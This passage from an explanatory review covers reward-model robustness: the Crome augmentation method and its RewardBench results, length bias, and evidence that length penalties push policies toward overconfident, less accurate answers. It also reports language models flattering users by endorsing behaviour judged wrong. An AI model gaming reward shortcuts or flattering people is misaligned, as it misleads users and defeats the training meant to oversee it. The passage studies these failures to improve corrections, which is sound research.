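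- The language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one quality. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- Two existing answers appear with an unrelated prompt, for which neither is any use. The reward model learns to score them equally.

With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores, each tie adds the loss

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

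which is lowest when $\Delta = 0$. (The printed objective gives this term the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since that would push the scores apart.) The tie loss acts much like a penalty and has its own weight, which Srivastava and colleagues keep at 1.

The ties are necessary because rewriting an answer rarely changes only one quality. A more complete answer is usually longer, so the first kind of pair can teach the reward model to favour length. But the ties only teach it to ignore length when both answers are off the subject. A reward model could satisfy them by checking relevance first and still favour the longer of two relevant answers.

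On RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, raised the accuracy of a nine-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier augmentation method, reached 82.5%. Crome's largest gain over RRM was 12 points, on safety prompts. With a model that scores each answer separately, Crome led RRM by only two points overall and did worse on the difficult chat prompts.

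They also tested the models on versions of the pairs with paraphrases, irrelevant text and other changes that preserve meaning. Crome beat the other two models on 21 of the 23 changes. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower on the altered pairs than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. Most of Crome's lead on the altered pairs was therefore already present on the original ones, which suggests that it is a better reward model in general more than that it is especially resistant to shortcuts. The comparison doesn't include ODIN or an MMD penalty, so it can't show whether changing the data works better than penalising a known attribute.

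*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also tries to strengthen the right signal, by measuring how well an answer matches the prompt's intent and using this in training. This raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.6% on a nine-billion-parameter model.

### When length carries information

The length of an answer can depend on its quality, whereas the background of a photo doesn't determine what kind of bird is in it. For example, a proof with a missing step is shorter than the complete proof. If complete answers tend to be longer, a reward that is independent of length must undervalue completeness. Conditioning on the label doesn't fully solve this, because preferred answers also differ in completeness. The ideal constraint would compare an answer with a padded version of itself, but such pairs are hard to produce.

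A penalty on length could favour another shortcut, flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for model and prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a published reward model, subtracting a penalty proportional to length from the score. At the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Flattery did not change significantly. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models give higher scores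 to the confident answers that remain. They applied the penalty during policy training, so the result does not show that ODIN or an MMD penalty would have the same effect.

Corrections fitted to one set of answers can also fail on another. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that recalibrates scores by length. Across all answers to one set of prompts, the method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, three of them more strongly than they had favoured longer ones before. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction applied to unfamiliar data raised one reward model's correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44 and made no significant difference to two others.

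Reporting worst-group accuracy would expose some of these failures, but not all. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers, including worst-group accuracy on fixed preference pairs, can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or removes useful information. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test data the same, and produces each of these outcomes by changing only the reference policy. They recommend also optimising against the corrected reward, with at least two reference policies, and measuring how correctness, length, confidence and flattery change. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they surveyed reports enough of these results to confirm that a bias has gone.
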